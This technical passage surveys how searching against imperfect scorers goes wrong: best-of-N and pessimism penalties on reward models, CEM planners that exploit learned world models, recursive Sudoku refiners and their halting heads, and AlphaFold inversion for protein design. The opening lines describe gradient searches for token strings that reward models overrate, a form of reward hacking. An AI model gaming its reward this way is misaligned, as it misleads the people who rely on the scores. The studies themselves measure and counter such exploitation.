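This changes how to interpret the modest gain that Kwa and colleagues found earlier when they used gradients to search for token sequences that another reward model would overrate. That reward model may have been more robust, but the search may also have missed its worst errors. A high benchmark rank doesn't show that a reward model is robust to such a search, because benchmarks test reward models on ordinary answers.

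Best-of-N would almost never return such gibberish, because it multiplies the probability of any output by at most N, and a normal language model practically never writes these strings. It exploits milder errors, such as a bias toward long, confident explanations.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If a scorer is less reliable on unusual answers, one can lower their scores. Reinforcement learning researchers call this *pessimism*. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, subtract a penalty from the reward model's score s:

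s(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

T is the list of activations in an intermediate layer of the reward model when it processes question x and answer y. P is a second, usually simpler network trained to predict those activations for the generator's ordinary answers. Its predictions tend to be poor for unfamiliar kinds of answers, which makes the penalty large.

They tested this with a generator of 3 billion parameters and up to 512 samples. P was trained only on GSM8K problems, so the other two benchmarks, a harder set of maths problems and a varied set of reasoning tasks, were new to it. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512:

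| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K the penalty prevented most of the decline. On the other two benchmarks the penalty alone worked better than the penalty combined with the reward model. On BIG-Bench Hard, accuracy with the combined score still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%, because the reward model had become misleading and the penalty only partly offset it.

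The penalty adds a modest amount of work. Training P required up to 5,000 examples and one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Each answer needs two more passes through a network, which can run in parallel with the scoring. One also has to choose the penalty's strength, λ. Fairly strong penalties worked best on GSM8K, and the right strength depends on how far one can trust the reward model.

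The choice of features matters more. When P learned to predict the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Versions of P that predicted the activations more accurately mostly selected worse answers, apparently because they also predicted the activations for unfamiliar answers well and so penalized those answers less.

The penalty measures familiarity, which is only loosely related to correctness. In one GSM8K example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. That solution also ignored the required answer format, and Yu and colleagues note that the penalty filters out badly formatted answers, so some of the gain may come from formatting rather than better judgement of the mathematics. The penalty is small for a wrong answer in a familiar style, and it may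 cause a correct but unusual answer to lose. Yu and colleagues prove that pessimism beats best-of-N, but their simplified setting excludes these cases by assuming that the reward model errs only in directions unrelated to true quality.

Huang and colleagues' more cautious method keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the generator's, so accuracy doesn't fall as N grows. But according to Yu and colleagues, it rarely beats ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N, because it limits how often good unusual answers are selected as well as overrated ones.

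## Planning through a learned world model

In Khattar and colleagues' robot experiments, the verifier was a physics simulator with deliberate errors. Planners that work from camera images often use a learned *world model* instead, a network that predicts what will happen if the robot takes certain actions.

A *latent* world model makes these predictions in a compressed form. An encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers, called the latent state. A predictor takes the current latent state and an action, and outputs the next latent state. The user sets the goal with an image of the desired outcome, which the encoder turns into a latent state z_g. For a candidate sequence of actions a, the predictor runs step by step to a final state ẑ(a), and the predicted cost is the squared distance from that state to the goal:

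ĉ(a) = ‖ẑ(a) − z_g‖²

The scorer here is the predicted cost, and lower values mark better plans. According to *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026), nothing else affects how the planner ranks them. The true objective is for the robot to reach the goal. The scorer can be wrong about this if the predictor is wrong about where the actions lead, or if the distance is a poor guide to how close the robot is to success.

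To find an action sequence whose predicted outcome is close to the goal, these planners usually use the *cross-entropy method*, or CEM. In a common setup, CEM draws 300 action sequences from a normal distribution, predicts the outcome of each and keeps the 30 whose predicted outcomes are nearest the goal. It then sets the mean and spread of the distribution to match those 30 and repeats the process. After 30 iterations, the robot carries out the mean of the final distribution. *Beyond Action Prediction* (2026) calculates that this takes 45,000 predictions per plan when each sequence has five prediction steps.

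Because CEM refits its distribution repeatedly, it can move much further from where it started than best-of-N can. If each refit reproduced the best 10% of sequences exactly, it would make those sequences ten times as likely, and a sequence that stayed in the best 10% would be 10 billion times as likely after ten refits. Best-of-9,000 scores as many sequences as the whole CEM search, but it can make a sequence at most 9,000 times as likely.

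### Longer searches that lose solved problems

Tian and colleagues carried out CEM's plan after every iteration, not just the last, always from the same starting position. In two of their tasks, Wall and TwoRoom, an agent has to go through a door into another room. In a third, Cube, a robot arm moves a cube. They used published world models, with DINO-WM on 148 Wall problems and LeWM on 200 problems each for TwoRoom and Cube.

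On Wall, the success rate peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, which is the same distance measured from the image the simulator actually reached, hit its minimum early and then rose. Success declined much less on Cube (from 0.68 to 0.64) and TwoRoom (from 0.80 to 0.77).

To see what CEM was selecting for on Wall, they also ran 50 candidates from single iterations in the simulator. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By iteration 20, only 44% did, so more than half of any apparent improvement was error. One likely reason is that selection makes the candidates more alike. If true costs have a variance of 1 and independent, normally distributed errors have a variance of 0.18, the share that carries over is 85%. If the variance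 of the true costs then shrinks to 0.14 and the error variance stays the same, the share falls to 44%.

Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it doesn't. A planner's *adversarial rate* is the fraction of problems solved by the plan of some iteration that the final plan fails. They measured it for thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. These included a third world model, JEPA-WM, and a second planner, MPPI, which averages its candidates and gives more weight to those with lower costs. Seven combinations lost 14% to 68% of the problems they had solved:

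| Task | Planner and world model | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
|---|---|---|
| Wall | MPPI with DINO-WM | 75 of 111 (68%) |
| Wall | CEM with DINO-WM | 64 of 122 (52%) |
| Wall | MPPI with JEPA-WM | 35 of 110 (32%) |
| Wall | CEM with JEPA-WM | 15 of 104 (14%) |
| Reacher | CEM with LeWM | 64 of 137 (47%) |
| Cube | MPPI with LeWM | 25 of 151 (17%) |
| Cube | CEM with LeWM | 25 of 152 (16%) |

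The other six lost at most 8%, including all three world models on Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position.

The adversarial rate is a harsh measure, because a problem counts as solved if any one of the 30 plans works. On Wall, CEM with DINO-WM solved 122 problems at some point but never more than about 83 at the same iteration. Part of the 52% therefore comes from problems that alternate between solved and unsolved. Average success fell from its peak by the equivalent of about 25 problems. Even so, in every case that allowed a comparison (61 problems on Wall and 21 on Cube), the scorer gave the failed final plan a lower predicted cost than an earlier plan that worked.

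### Why the prediction hides the failure

One might hope to catch bad plans with a novelty score, which measures how unusual the predicted states are. Such scores barely separate failed plans from good ones, because the search has already pulled the predicted final state close to the goal. The goal comes from an ordinary image, so it lies near some training example z_d. By the triangle inequality,

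‖ẑ − z_d‖ ≤ ‖ẑ − z_g‖ + ‖z_g − z_d‖

The search makes the first term on the right small, and the second doesn't depend on the plan, so the predicted ending is close to the training data whether or not the plan works. For all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall, and 95% of those on Cube, the predicted ending was as close to the training data as a real frame is.

Tian and colleagues measured each score by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failed plan as more likely to fail than a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The distance to the nearest training example had an AUROC of 0.47 on Wall and 0.46 on Cube, while the predicted cost had 0.51 and 0.55. The best of several other novelty scores had 0.56 and 0.63.

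On Wall, some adversarial plans used larger actions than any in the training data, so checking the actions instead of the predicted states helped a little in detecting them. The share of out-of-range actions had an AUROC of 0.63. Clipping every action to the training range lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37%. On Cube, only 3% of actions were out of range, and clipping left the rate at 16%. The adversarial plans there combine ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model predicts wrongly.

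### The round-trip check

A planner can check its predicted states against the planned actions, since the two should agree, whereas a classifier has nothing to compare an adversarial image with. Tian and colleagues trained a small network g to infer the actions that lead from one latent state to the next. During planning, they apply g to the predicted states and penalize any mismatch between the inferred and planned actions. They call this the *round-trip check*, because it goes from actions to predicted states and back.

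These world models predict one state for every block of five actions, so the network can't recover the individual actions. An agent that moves 1 unit five times ends up in the same place as one that moves 5 units and then waits. The network therefore predicts only the sum of each block. On TwoRoom, it explained 96% of the variation in these sums, whereas a network that tried to predict single actions did no better than always guessing the average. The penalty for a plan of H blocks is

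r(a) = (1/H) Σₜ ‖g(ẑₜ, ẑₜ₊₁) − S(aₜ)‖²

where S(aₜ) is the sum of the planned actions in block t. CEM then minimizes ĉ + β · (σ(ĉ)/σ(r)) · r, where σ is the standard deviation over the current candidates. With β = 1, the two terms vary equally among the candidates. The check doesn't have to identify bad plans reliably. It only has to penalize an adversarial plan more than a good one, by enough to cancel the adversarial plan's advantage in predicted cost.

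On Wall, this raised the success of the final plan from 0.39 to 0.76, well above the other remedies that left the world model alone:

| Method on Wall | Success |
|---|---|
| CEM, 30 iterations | 0.39 |
| CEM with clipped actions | 0.52 |
| CEM stopped at its best iteration | 0.56 |
| Penalty for disagreement among five predictors | 0.61 |
| Check on single actions | 0.64 |
| Round-trip check | 0.76 |
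| World model fine-tuned on corrected positions | 0.82 |

The last row suggests where the errors come from. The training data for Wall contain the agent's position as well as images. In the images, the agent moves two units per unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves only one. The model learned both rates and predicted position changes half as large as the real ones. CEM exploited this error by choosing actions that were too large. Fine-tuning on corrected positions cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. In a test on 50 problems, the same fine-tuning reached a success rate of 42% with the original positions and 84% with the corrected ones, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

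Wall is thus an extreme case, caused by a fault in the data that didn't show up in the usual validation loss. The check also helped in other settings, raising CEM's success from 0.64 to 0.79 on Cube and MPPI's from 0.56 to 0.94 on Wall with JEPA-WM. It added 0.2% to 3.1% to planning time in the runs where this was measured. On Reacher, where the actions are joint torques whose effects aren't simply additive, success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41.

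The check isn't worth adding to every planner. Among those with low adversarial rates it brought no significant gain, and with JEPA-WM on Push-T success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. It may also be open to exploitation, since g is a learned network too. When the search on Wall ran for 60 iterations instead of 30, success with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. (Another approach is to fine-tune the world model on adversarial trajectories.)

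### Studies in which more search helps

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, found large gains from searching more. They compared a small CEM search, with 5 iterations of 64 sequences, to the standard 30 iterations of 300. Each figure is the percentage of 144 episodes that succeeded. In the last column, the robot carried out a sixth of each plan, took a new image and planned again:

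| World model | Task | One plan, small search | One plan, standard search | Replanning, standard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEPA-WM | PointMaze | 61.8 | 77.1 | 91.0 |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | 12.5 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | 27.1 | 73.6 | 87.5 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | 16.0 | 64.6 | 72.9 |

This is consistent with the decline on Wall. Zhang and Li tested only two budgets, so they would have missed a peak between them, and five small iterations are probably too few to get near the peak. The 73.6% for JEPA-WM on Wall is close to the 0.71 that Tian and colleagues measured after 30 iterations. The DINO-WM figures differ more, but the two teams used separately trained versions of that model.

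Zhang and Li also ran every candidate from the last iteration in the simulator. After the small search on PointMaze, the top-scored candidate succeeded in 56.2% of episodes and a random one in 34.0%. After the standard search, the figures were 75.7% and 76.9%. The search had produced good candidates, but choosing among them by score was no better than choosing at random, even though at least one would have succeeded in 91.7% of episodes.

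The source of the ranking errors depends on the task. When Zhang and Li replaced the predicted final state with the encoding of the image the robot actually reached, the ranking on PointMaze became almost perfect, so the errors there came mainly from the predictor. On Push-T the replacement hardly helped, so the latent distance itself was a poor basis for ranking.

Another scorer, trained for PointMaze, ranked a fixed set of candidates better than the latent distance did. Re-ranking CEM's candidates with this scorer lowered the number of successful episodes from 33 of 48 to 28, and having CEM search against it directly lowered the number to 21. Exploitation may explain some of that drop, but many of the plans chosen with the scorer ended closer to the goal when velocity was counted, and the success test ignores velocity.

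### When a perfect predictor still fails

Planning can fail even with a perfect predictor. *IMWM* (Gao, Han et al., 2026) replaced LeWM's predictor with the simulator and kept the latent distance, the 9,000 sequences per plan and the replanning. Success rose only from 66.2% to 76.8% on Cube and went from 87.7% to 85.5% on TwoRoom. In 127 of the 139 failures on Cube and 86 of the 87 on TwoRoom, neither of the two logged candidate populations contained a sequence that reached the goal. When a population did contain one, the latent distance nearly always ranked a successful sequence first.

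They conclude that the search was the bottleneck. The evidence is strong but not conclusive, because each count covers only 300 of the 9,000 candidates scored, apparently from the end of the search. CEM could have found a solution in an earlier iteration and then dropped it. The gain of about 11 points on Cube is still informative, and with replanning, the round-trip check raised success on that task by a similar amount, from 0.70 to 0.81. Prediction errors therefore probably account for some of the failures on Cube, and missed solutions for many of the rest.

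A planner can misjudge action sequences even when its predictions are exact, as *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) shows with sixteen robot-arm tasks. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that came closest to a target. When it used the simulator for prediction and scored actions by true distance, it succeeded in 92% of episodes with the target five steps away but only 41% with the target twenty steps away. With the learned model, it succeeded in 40% at twenty steps. A good plan may first have to move away from the target, for example to bring the gripper into position, and scoring only five steps ahead penalizes this. In one drawer-closing task with the learned model, about 75% of random action sequences scored better than an expert's over five steps, but none did when the model predicted all twenty.

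More search can't fix an objective like this. Ten times as many candidates still gave no successes in 60 episodes on three tasks that the planner had failed. Predicting further ahead raised success with a distant goal from 30% to 47% for the same amount of computation. Adding intermediate targets five steps apart instead raised it to 76%, but those targets came from an expert's solution to the same episode, so a robot wouldn't normally have them.

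*Search or Scoring?* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of failure by computing the predicted cost of a solution already known to work. In a door-opening task, the model predicted a cost of 0.79 for CEM's plan and 1.00 for the known solution, but executing CEM's plan left the door only partly open, with an actual cost of 1.67. The scorer was wrong, so a better search would only have found more such plans. In a Push-T episode, the model correctly predicted that CEM's plan would fail and the known solution would succeed, but CEM never sampled a plan with a predicted cost as low as the known solution's.

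If the search is causing failures, a better starting point can help more than a longer search. Gao, Han and colleagues centred CEM's first distribution on the recorded actions from the most similar demonstration. With the ordinary learned predictor, this raised success from 66.2% to 88.3% on Cube and from 87.7% to 98.2% on TwoRoom, but lowered it from 83.2% to 64.8% on Reacher. Alrasheed and colleagues instead used the world model to choose among eight action sequences from a trained policy, given the same kind of intermediate targets. Success rose from 65% with the policy alone to 77%. On a subset of seven tasks, success stopped improving beyond sixteen candidates.

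### Task, budget and replanning

In most of these results, success rises quickly over the first few hundred or few thousand sequences, while candidates still differ a lot in quality. After that it levels off or falls, depending on how large the scorer's errors are among the remaining plans. Success on Wall peaked after 3,300 sequences, ten times Zhang and Li's small budget and about a third of their large one.

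Replanning makes a late decline hard to see because it replaces the predicted state with a real one before the robot has gone far off course, and each new search starts over. With the published settings for Wall, which stop each search after 10 iterations and then replan, CEM succeeded on 88% of problems, compared with 89% with the round-trip check. In tests with replanning on one or two sets of 50 episodes per task, Gao, Han and colleagues found almost no difference between 15, 30 and 60 iterations.

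Replanning also adds search, which sometimes explains all of its benefit. On Push-T with the small budget, replanning raised success from 12.5% to 36.1%. But when Zhang and Li used the same total number of sequences on a single plan, success reached 48.6%, so the new images brought no benefit. On PointMaze the new images clearly helped, since replanning with at most 1,920 sequences succeeded 89.6% of the time, compared with 77.1% for a single plan with 9,000.

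In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest adequate planning budget in 16 pairings of a world model with a task, all with replanning. They chose each budget on one set of episodes and tested it on another. On average, 30% of the full budget was enough, and in 14 of the 16 pairings the chosen budget lowered the success rate by at most 2 percentage points.

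Their results also differ by task, in line with the adversarial rates. On Cube, the smaller search did better with all five world models, by 2 to 5 points. Each difference is small given only 100 episodes, but if budget made no difference, the smaller search would do better with all five models only about 3% of the time. On Push-T, where adversarial rates were low, the smaller search did worse with three of the five models, by up to 6 points.

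Reacher fits this pattern less well. LeWM's adversarial rate on Reacher was 47%, which suggests stopping early, yet Li and colleagues found that it needed 80% of the full budget. Replanning matters a great deal on this task. The success rate was 37% with a single plan and 82% in Li and colleagues' full-budget runs, although the two studies used different problems. A much shorter search was better with another model, INTACT, which starts CEM from the output of a trained policy. A single iteration of 300 sequences succeeded in 100% of episodes, compared with 85% for the full search.

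## How refiners trained end to end work and fail

A planner scores many candidate plans and keeps the best ones. A refiner works on a single draft and improves it with an update that it learned in training. In general form, it holds a list of numbers z, its *state*, and applies the same network f to it repeatedly:

z ← f(z, x)

where x is the problem. An output layer decodes the state into an answer, such as a digit for every cell of a Sudoku grid. Training adjusts the weights of f to bring this answer closer to the known solution.

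### Two refiners for Sudoku

In the Tiny Recursive Model, the state consists of the draft answer and the scratchpad, and the same network updates both. The network updates the scratchpad when its input includes the puzzle and rewrites the answer when it doesn't. On Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of hard puzzles, the model solves 87.4% in a single run. When Jolicoeur-Martineau used separate networks for the two jobs, the model solved only 82.4%.

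Training is only partly end to end. In the Tiny Recursive Model, the first two of the three cycles in each improvement step run without gradients, and backpropagation passes through all seven updates of the third. The older Hierarchical Reasoning Model backpropagated through only its last two updates. Its designers assumed that the state had almost stopped changing by then, so those updates alone would give roughly the right gradient. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that the state was still changing considerably. When backpropagation was limited to the last two updates, the Tiny Recursive Model solved 56.5% of the puzzles instead of 87.4%.

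The 87.4% also depends on the architecture. It comes from a version without self-attention, the mechanism transformers use to combine information from different positions. The version with self-attention solved 74.7%. On 30-by-30 mazes, however, the version with self-attention solved 85.3% and the version without it solved none.

The model in *Fixed-Point Reasoners* has a single state and no scratchpad. It stops when it gets close to a *fixed point*, a state that the update leaves unchanged. To detect this, it computes the relative size of the next change,

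r = ‖z − f(z, x)‖ / ‖f(z, x)‖

and stops once r falls below a threshold such as 0.1. If r stops improving, the model takes smaller steps, replacing z with η·f(z, x) + (1 − η)·z and gradually lowering η. This doesn't move the fixed points, because wherever f(z, x) equals z, the mixture equals z too. The model solves 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme in a single run.

Repeating the same layers seems essential for this task. In *Equilibrium Reasoners* (Huang, Geng and Kolter, 2026), an ordinary network with 64 different layers solved 2.6% of the puzzles, while a looped network, a Tiny Recursive Model, solved 84.8%.

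### Why the update doesn't seek out errors

The loss in refiner training compares the answer with a known solution, so it contains no learned estimate of quality that the network could exploit. If the loss on a training puzzle reaches zero, the network has solved that puzzle, though it may have memorized the solution. Jolicoeur-Martineau found that using four layers instead of two, with about the same amount of computation, lowered test accuracy from 87.4% to 79.5%, apparently because the larger network overfitted its 1,000 training puzzles. Overfitting leads to mistakes on new puzzles, but nothing at inference searches for them.

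Each improvement step in training starts from the previous step's draft, so the network also learns to correct its own typical errors. A scorer trained on a fixed set of examples is not trained on the candidates that a search will find.

A toy problem illustrates the difference. Suppose the candidates are numbers and the true value of y is −(y − 2)², so the best answer is 2. A scorer trained on numbers between 0 and 4 is exact in that range but has a false peak at 8:

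s(y) = max( −(y − 2)², 5 − (y − 8)² )

The two parts are equal at about y = 4.58. Gradient ascent from any lower starting point correctly climbs to 2. But from 5, with a step size of 0.1, it moves to 5.6, then 6.08, and on towards 8, where the score is 5 and the true value is −36. A random search between 0 and 10 also ends near 8 if it draws enough samples, because the false peak is higher than the real one.

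Now take a refiner that predicts an answer a and moves its draft half of the remaining distance in each pass:

y ← y + (a − y)/2

If a is 2, a draft of 10 becomes 6, then 4, then 3, and after ten passes it is within 0.01 of the right answer. It doesn't stop at 8, because the update contains no peak to climb. But if the network predicts 7 instead of 2 on an unfamiliar problem, the draft goes from 10 to 8.5, 7.75 and 7.375, and approaches 7. Its steps shrink at the same rate in both cases, so a rule that stops the refiner once its state has settled would also stop it at the wrong answer.

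### Wrong fixed points

A real refiner's update depends on the current draft; it doesn't compute a separate prediction a and then move towards it. One puzzle can therefore have several fixed points, and some may decode to wrong answers.

*Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* found such points in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The model's loss falls smoothly from step to step when averaged over many puzzles, but on a single hard puzzle it typically stays almost flat for many steps and then, if the model succeeds, suddenly drops to zero. During the flat stretch, the state often stays near a wrong fixed point. In the one puzzle the paper maps in detail, starting states close to the right fixed point led to the solution in one or two steps, while states closer to the wrong one stayed there for many steps or for good.

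*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) adds random noise to the Tiny Recursive Model's scratchpad before every improvement step, to try to move the model away from wrong answers where it gets stuck. On one puzzle that the model had failed, 92 of 100 noisy runs stayed in the same wrong region, while the other 8 escaped and found the solution.

Illouz (2026), in *Resample the Answer*, tested which part of the state keeps the model stuck. After a failed run, the model continued for up to 16 more rounds of 16 steps each. In some tests, random values replaced either the scratchpad or the draft answer at the start of each round. The second benchmark, Pencil Puzzle Bench, contains several kinds of logic puzzle. These are the shares of failed puzzles that the model then solved:

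| Replaced before each round | Sudoku-Extreme | Pencil Puzzle Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% | 16% |
| Scratchpad | 74% | 19% |
| Draft answer | 89% | 34% |

Most of the Sudoku failures only needed the model to run for longer, but most failures on Pencil Puzzle Bench persisted. Replacing the scratchpad hardly helped, apparently because the network soon rebuilt the old one from the puzzle and the old answer. Replacing the answer helped more, which suggests that a wrong answer keeps the model stuck because every later update starts from it.

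### Longer runs and unfamiliar problems

Some refiners still work when run for far more steps than they took in training. *Equilibrium Reasoners* trained a model with at most 16 iterations, and the model's accuracy was still improving after more than 1,000 at inference. Training starts from random states and adds noise along the way, to make the correct fixed points easier to reach from different directions.

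Even with this model, extra steps can make results worse. In *Energy-Guided Recursive Model*, Zhao and Tang (2026) ran it 128 times on each of 1,000 mazes. At least one run was right for 99.9% of the mazes after 16 steps, but for only 99.3% after 64 steps.

On very easy Sudoku puzzles, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model drifts away from some correct answers and never finds others, even when only one cell is blank. Nothing in its design forces it to preserve the given digits. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* attributes these failures to the training set, which contains only very hard puzzles, so the network is rarely trained on nearly complete grids. Adding an easier copy of each training puzzle, with some of its blanks filled in, eliminated the failures on easy puzzles and raised accuracy on hard ones from 55.0% to 59.9%.

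Architecture can matter as much as training data. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* trained models to combine sequences of 32 permutations and tested them on sequences of up to 128. At length 128, the Tiny Recursive Model was right 45.8% of the time. Adding a small layer that combines each position with the ones just before it, which suits this task, raised that to 91.4%. The fixed-point model reached 98.1%.

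### How a halting head brings back a scorer

The Tiny Recursive Model gives the same answer every time it runs on a puzzle, so repeated runs are useful only with added noise. The system then has to choose among different answers. Sghaier and colleagues used the model's *halting head*, a small extra output that estimates whether the current answer is right. Its training target is 1 if the whole answer matches the solution and 0 otherwise. They ran the model 100 times per puzzle and kept the answer with the highest estimate, which is best-of-N with the halting head as the scorer. Accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 87.28% to 98.75%.

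The halting head made few mistakes on validation puzzles from Pencil Puzzle Bench. At least one of the 100 runs was right for 96.0% of the puzzles. The head's choice was right for 94.6%, while the most common answer was right for only 86.2%.

Zhao and Tang found larger gaps when they repeated this kind of test with 128 runs of the model from *Equilibrium Reasoners*. They compared its halting head with an energy that they wrote by hand from the rules of each puzzle, which penalizes faults such as repeated digits or broken paths:

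| Puzzles | One run | Most common answer | Halting head | Rule-based energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 89.31% | 97.90% | 98.54% | 98.83% |
| Pencil Puzzle Bench | 68.44% | 79.07% | 83.39% | 88.04% |
| Mazes | 89.10% | 97.80% | 97.30% | 99.30% |

The rule-based energy picked a correct answer whenever the runs contained one. The halting head missed 14 solvable puzzles out of 301 on Pencil Puzzle Bench, and on the mazes it did slightly worse than a majority vote.

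These errors limit the benefit of sampling, but they don't seem to cause overoptimization at this scale. In Sghaier's tests, accuracy kept rising up to 100 runs. One likely reason is that the noise is random, so it doesn't push the state towards high estimates. Another is that the head trained on states the refiner produced. Zhao and Tang tried a search that the head does influence, in which parallel runs with different amounts of randomness swap places depending on the head's scores. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, accuracy stayed at 83.39%, and the number of puzzles with at least one correct run fell by only two, from 88.04% to 87.38% of the total.

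Illouz uses the halting head to decide which puzzles to retry. The model runs once on each puzzle. If the head rejects the answer, the model tries again from random draft answers, up to 64 times, until the head accepts one. This raised accuracy from 85.9% to 99.4% on Sudoku-Extreme, with about twice the computation of a single run, and from 68.8% to 85.6% on Pencil Puzzle Bench, with about seven times the computation. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, the head accepted 12 of the 96 wrong first answers. The model never retries those puzzles, so the method could solve at most 296 of the 308 puzzles (96%) even with unlimited attempts. On Sudoku-Extreme, the head accepted only 1 of 141 wrong answers.

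*Equilibrium Reasoners* selects the runs whose state has settled most completely, so it needs no learned head to score them. Combined with many iterations and restarts, this selection gave 99.8% on Sudoku-Extreme. Settling is also an imperfect score, because a state can settle at a wrong fixed point.

### Whether a refiner has a hidden objective

The halving update in the toy problem is also a step of gradient ascent on −(y − a)²/4. A trained update can therefore be equivalent to an optimizer even if nobody wrote down an objective. We can use calculus to test whether an update has this property.

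Each update moves the state z by v(z) = f(z, x) − z. The *Jacobian* of v is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th component of v changes with the j-th component of z. If v is the gradient of a scalar S, this entry is the second derivative ∂²S/∂zᵢ∂zⱼ. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the entry in row i and column j equals the one in row j and column i, which makes the Jacobian symmetric. Conversely, if v is smooth on ordinary Euclidean space and its Jacobian is symmetric everywhere, v is the gradient of some scalar.

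The structure of most networks doesn't guarantee that they pass this test. Suppose v(z) = W₂σ(W₁z), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ applies the same function to each entry of its input. The Jacobian is W₂DW₁, where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of σ at W₁z. The Jacobian is symmetric for every D if W₂ is the transpose of W₁, but training the two matrices separately won't generally make them transposes of each other.

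Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, derive a similar condition for self-attention. Attention updates a vector z by adding a weighted average of the vectors Vhᵢ, where the hᵢ represent other tokens and V is a weight matrix. The weights in this average are proportional to exp(zᵀWhᵢ/T), where W is another matrix and T is a constant. Now consider the energy

F(z) = −T log Σᵢ exp(zᵀWhᵢ/T)

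The direction in which F falls fastest is the weighted average of the vectors Whᵢ, with the same weights. If V is a positive multiple of W, attention therefore takes exactly one step of gradient descent on F. But ordinary transformers learn V separately from W. Each layer also has its own weights, so successive layers need not lower the same energy. A looped model reuses its weights, so it fits this description better, but V would still need to be a positive multiple of W.

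Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) built *NRGPT*, a language model that satisfies such conditions. It applies one block repeatedly, and each update is an energy gradient multiplied by a matrix. They prove that the energy eventually falls if this matrix has a particular form, but they report that models of this kind don't necessarily perform best. In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) also define a refiner's update as the gradient of an energy. The Tiny Recursive Model's updates are not constrained in this way.

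A refiner that fails the symmetry test might still lower some scalar at every step. For example, suppose the arrow at each point (a, b) on a plane is (−a − b, a − b). Small steps along these arrows spiral into the origin and always lower a² + b², even though the arrows' Jacobian isn't symmetric. Any process that settles lowers some scalar, such as the number of steps left before it gets within a small distance of its resting point. We therefore learn little about how a refiner works from knowing that such a scalar exists.

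Oscillation is also ambiguous evidence about whether a refiner has a hidden objective. Gradient descent on an objective has a symmetric Jacobian, which has only real eigenvalues, so the state can't spiral around a fixed point. But it can jump back and forth across a minimum if the step is too large, so the occasional oscillation that *Fixed-Point Reasoners* reports in its model's state doesn't rule out a hidden objective.

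For Sudoku, *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* proposes an objective, the number of surplus digits in all rows, columns and boxes. A row with three 5s, for example, adds 2. In the puzzle that the paper maps in detail, this count was slightly higher between the two fixed points than at the wrong one, so the wrong fixed point lay in a shallow dip. The paper warns that it would be premature to conclude that the model minimizes this count. If it did, its failures still wouldn't be exploitation, which means finding a wrong answer that the objective scores as good. The count is zero only for a grid that obeys the rules, and it is above zero at the wrong fixed point, so the model would have got stuck at a poor value.

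### AlphaFold forward and inverted

AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's network for predicting a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence, can act as either a refiner or a scorer. In normal use, it predicts a structure, then feeds the prediction back in as input and improves it over several passes, a process its developers call recycling. Training compares the result with experimentally determined structures.

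To design a new protein, one can keep AlphaFold's weights fixed and change the sequence until the network confidently predicts a well-defined structure. As in feature visualization, the search changes the network's input and uses its output as a score. *Robust deep learning–based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN* (Dauparas, Anishchenko and colleagues, 2022) describes such a search, which starts from a random sequence and makes random changes to it. When the researchers tried to produce 150 of the resulting proteins in bacteria, most were insoluble, and the median yield was 9 milligrams of soluble protein per litre of culture.

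In *De novo protein design by inversion of the AlphaFold structure prediction network* (2023), Goverde, Wolf, Khakzad and colleagues optimized sequences to match chosen target structures. Their first designs had too many water-repelling amino acids on the surface, so they added a step to correct this. AlphaFold-style predictions then looked right, but only 7 of the 39 designs tested in the laboratory folded and were stable in solution.

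Recycling does not protect against this kind of search, because the forward network processes an optimized sequence like any other input and predicts the desired structure for it. A refiner avoids exploitation only as long as nobody searches for inputs that produce a particular output.

ProteinMPNN, introduced by Dauparas and colleagues, rescued many of the failed designs. The network takes a protein's backbone, the chain's shape without its side groups, and outputs a suitable sequence. It learned to do this from known proteins, so it is an amortized network. It takes 1.2 seconds for a chain of 100 amino acids, compared with 258.8 seconds for Rosetta, an older program that searches for a sequence with low physical energy. On natural backbones, ProteinMPNN's sequences matched 52.4% of the original amino acids, compared with 32.9% for Rosetta's.

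The rescue kept backbones from the AlphaFold search but replaced their sequences with newly generated ones. Of 96 redesigned proteins, 73 were soluble, with a median yield of 247 milligrams per litre, and 50 formed the intended single chains or assemblies. The redesign covered only some of the original backbones, so the original and redesigned proteins aren't perfectly comparable, but the improvement is large. It suggests that the search had found usable shapes and that most of the problem lay in the sequences.

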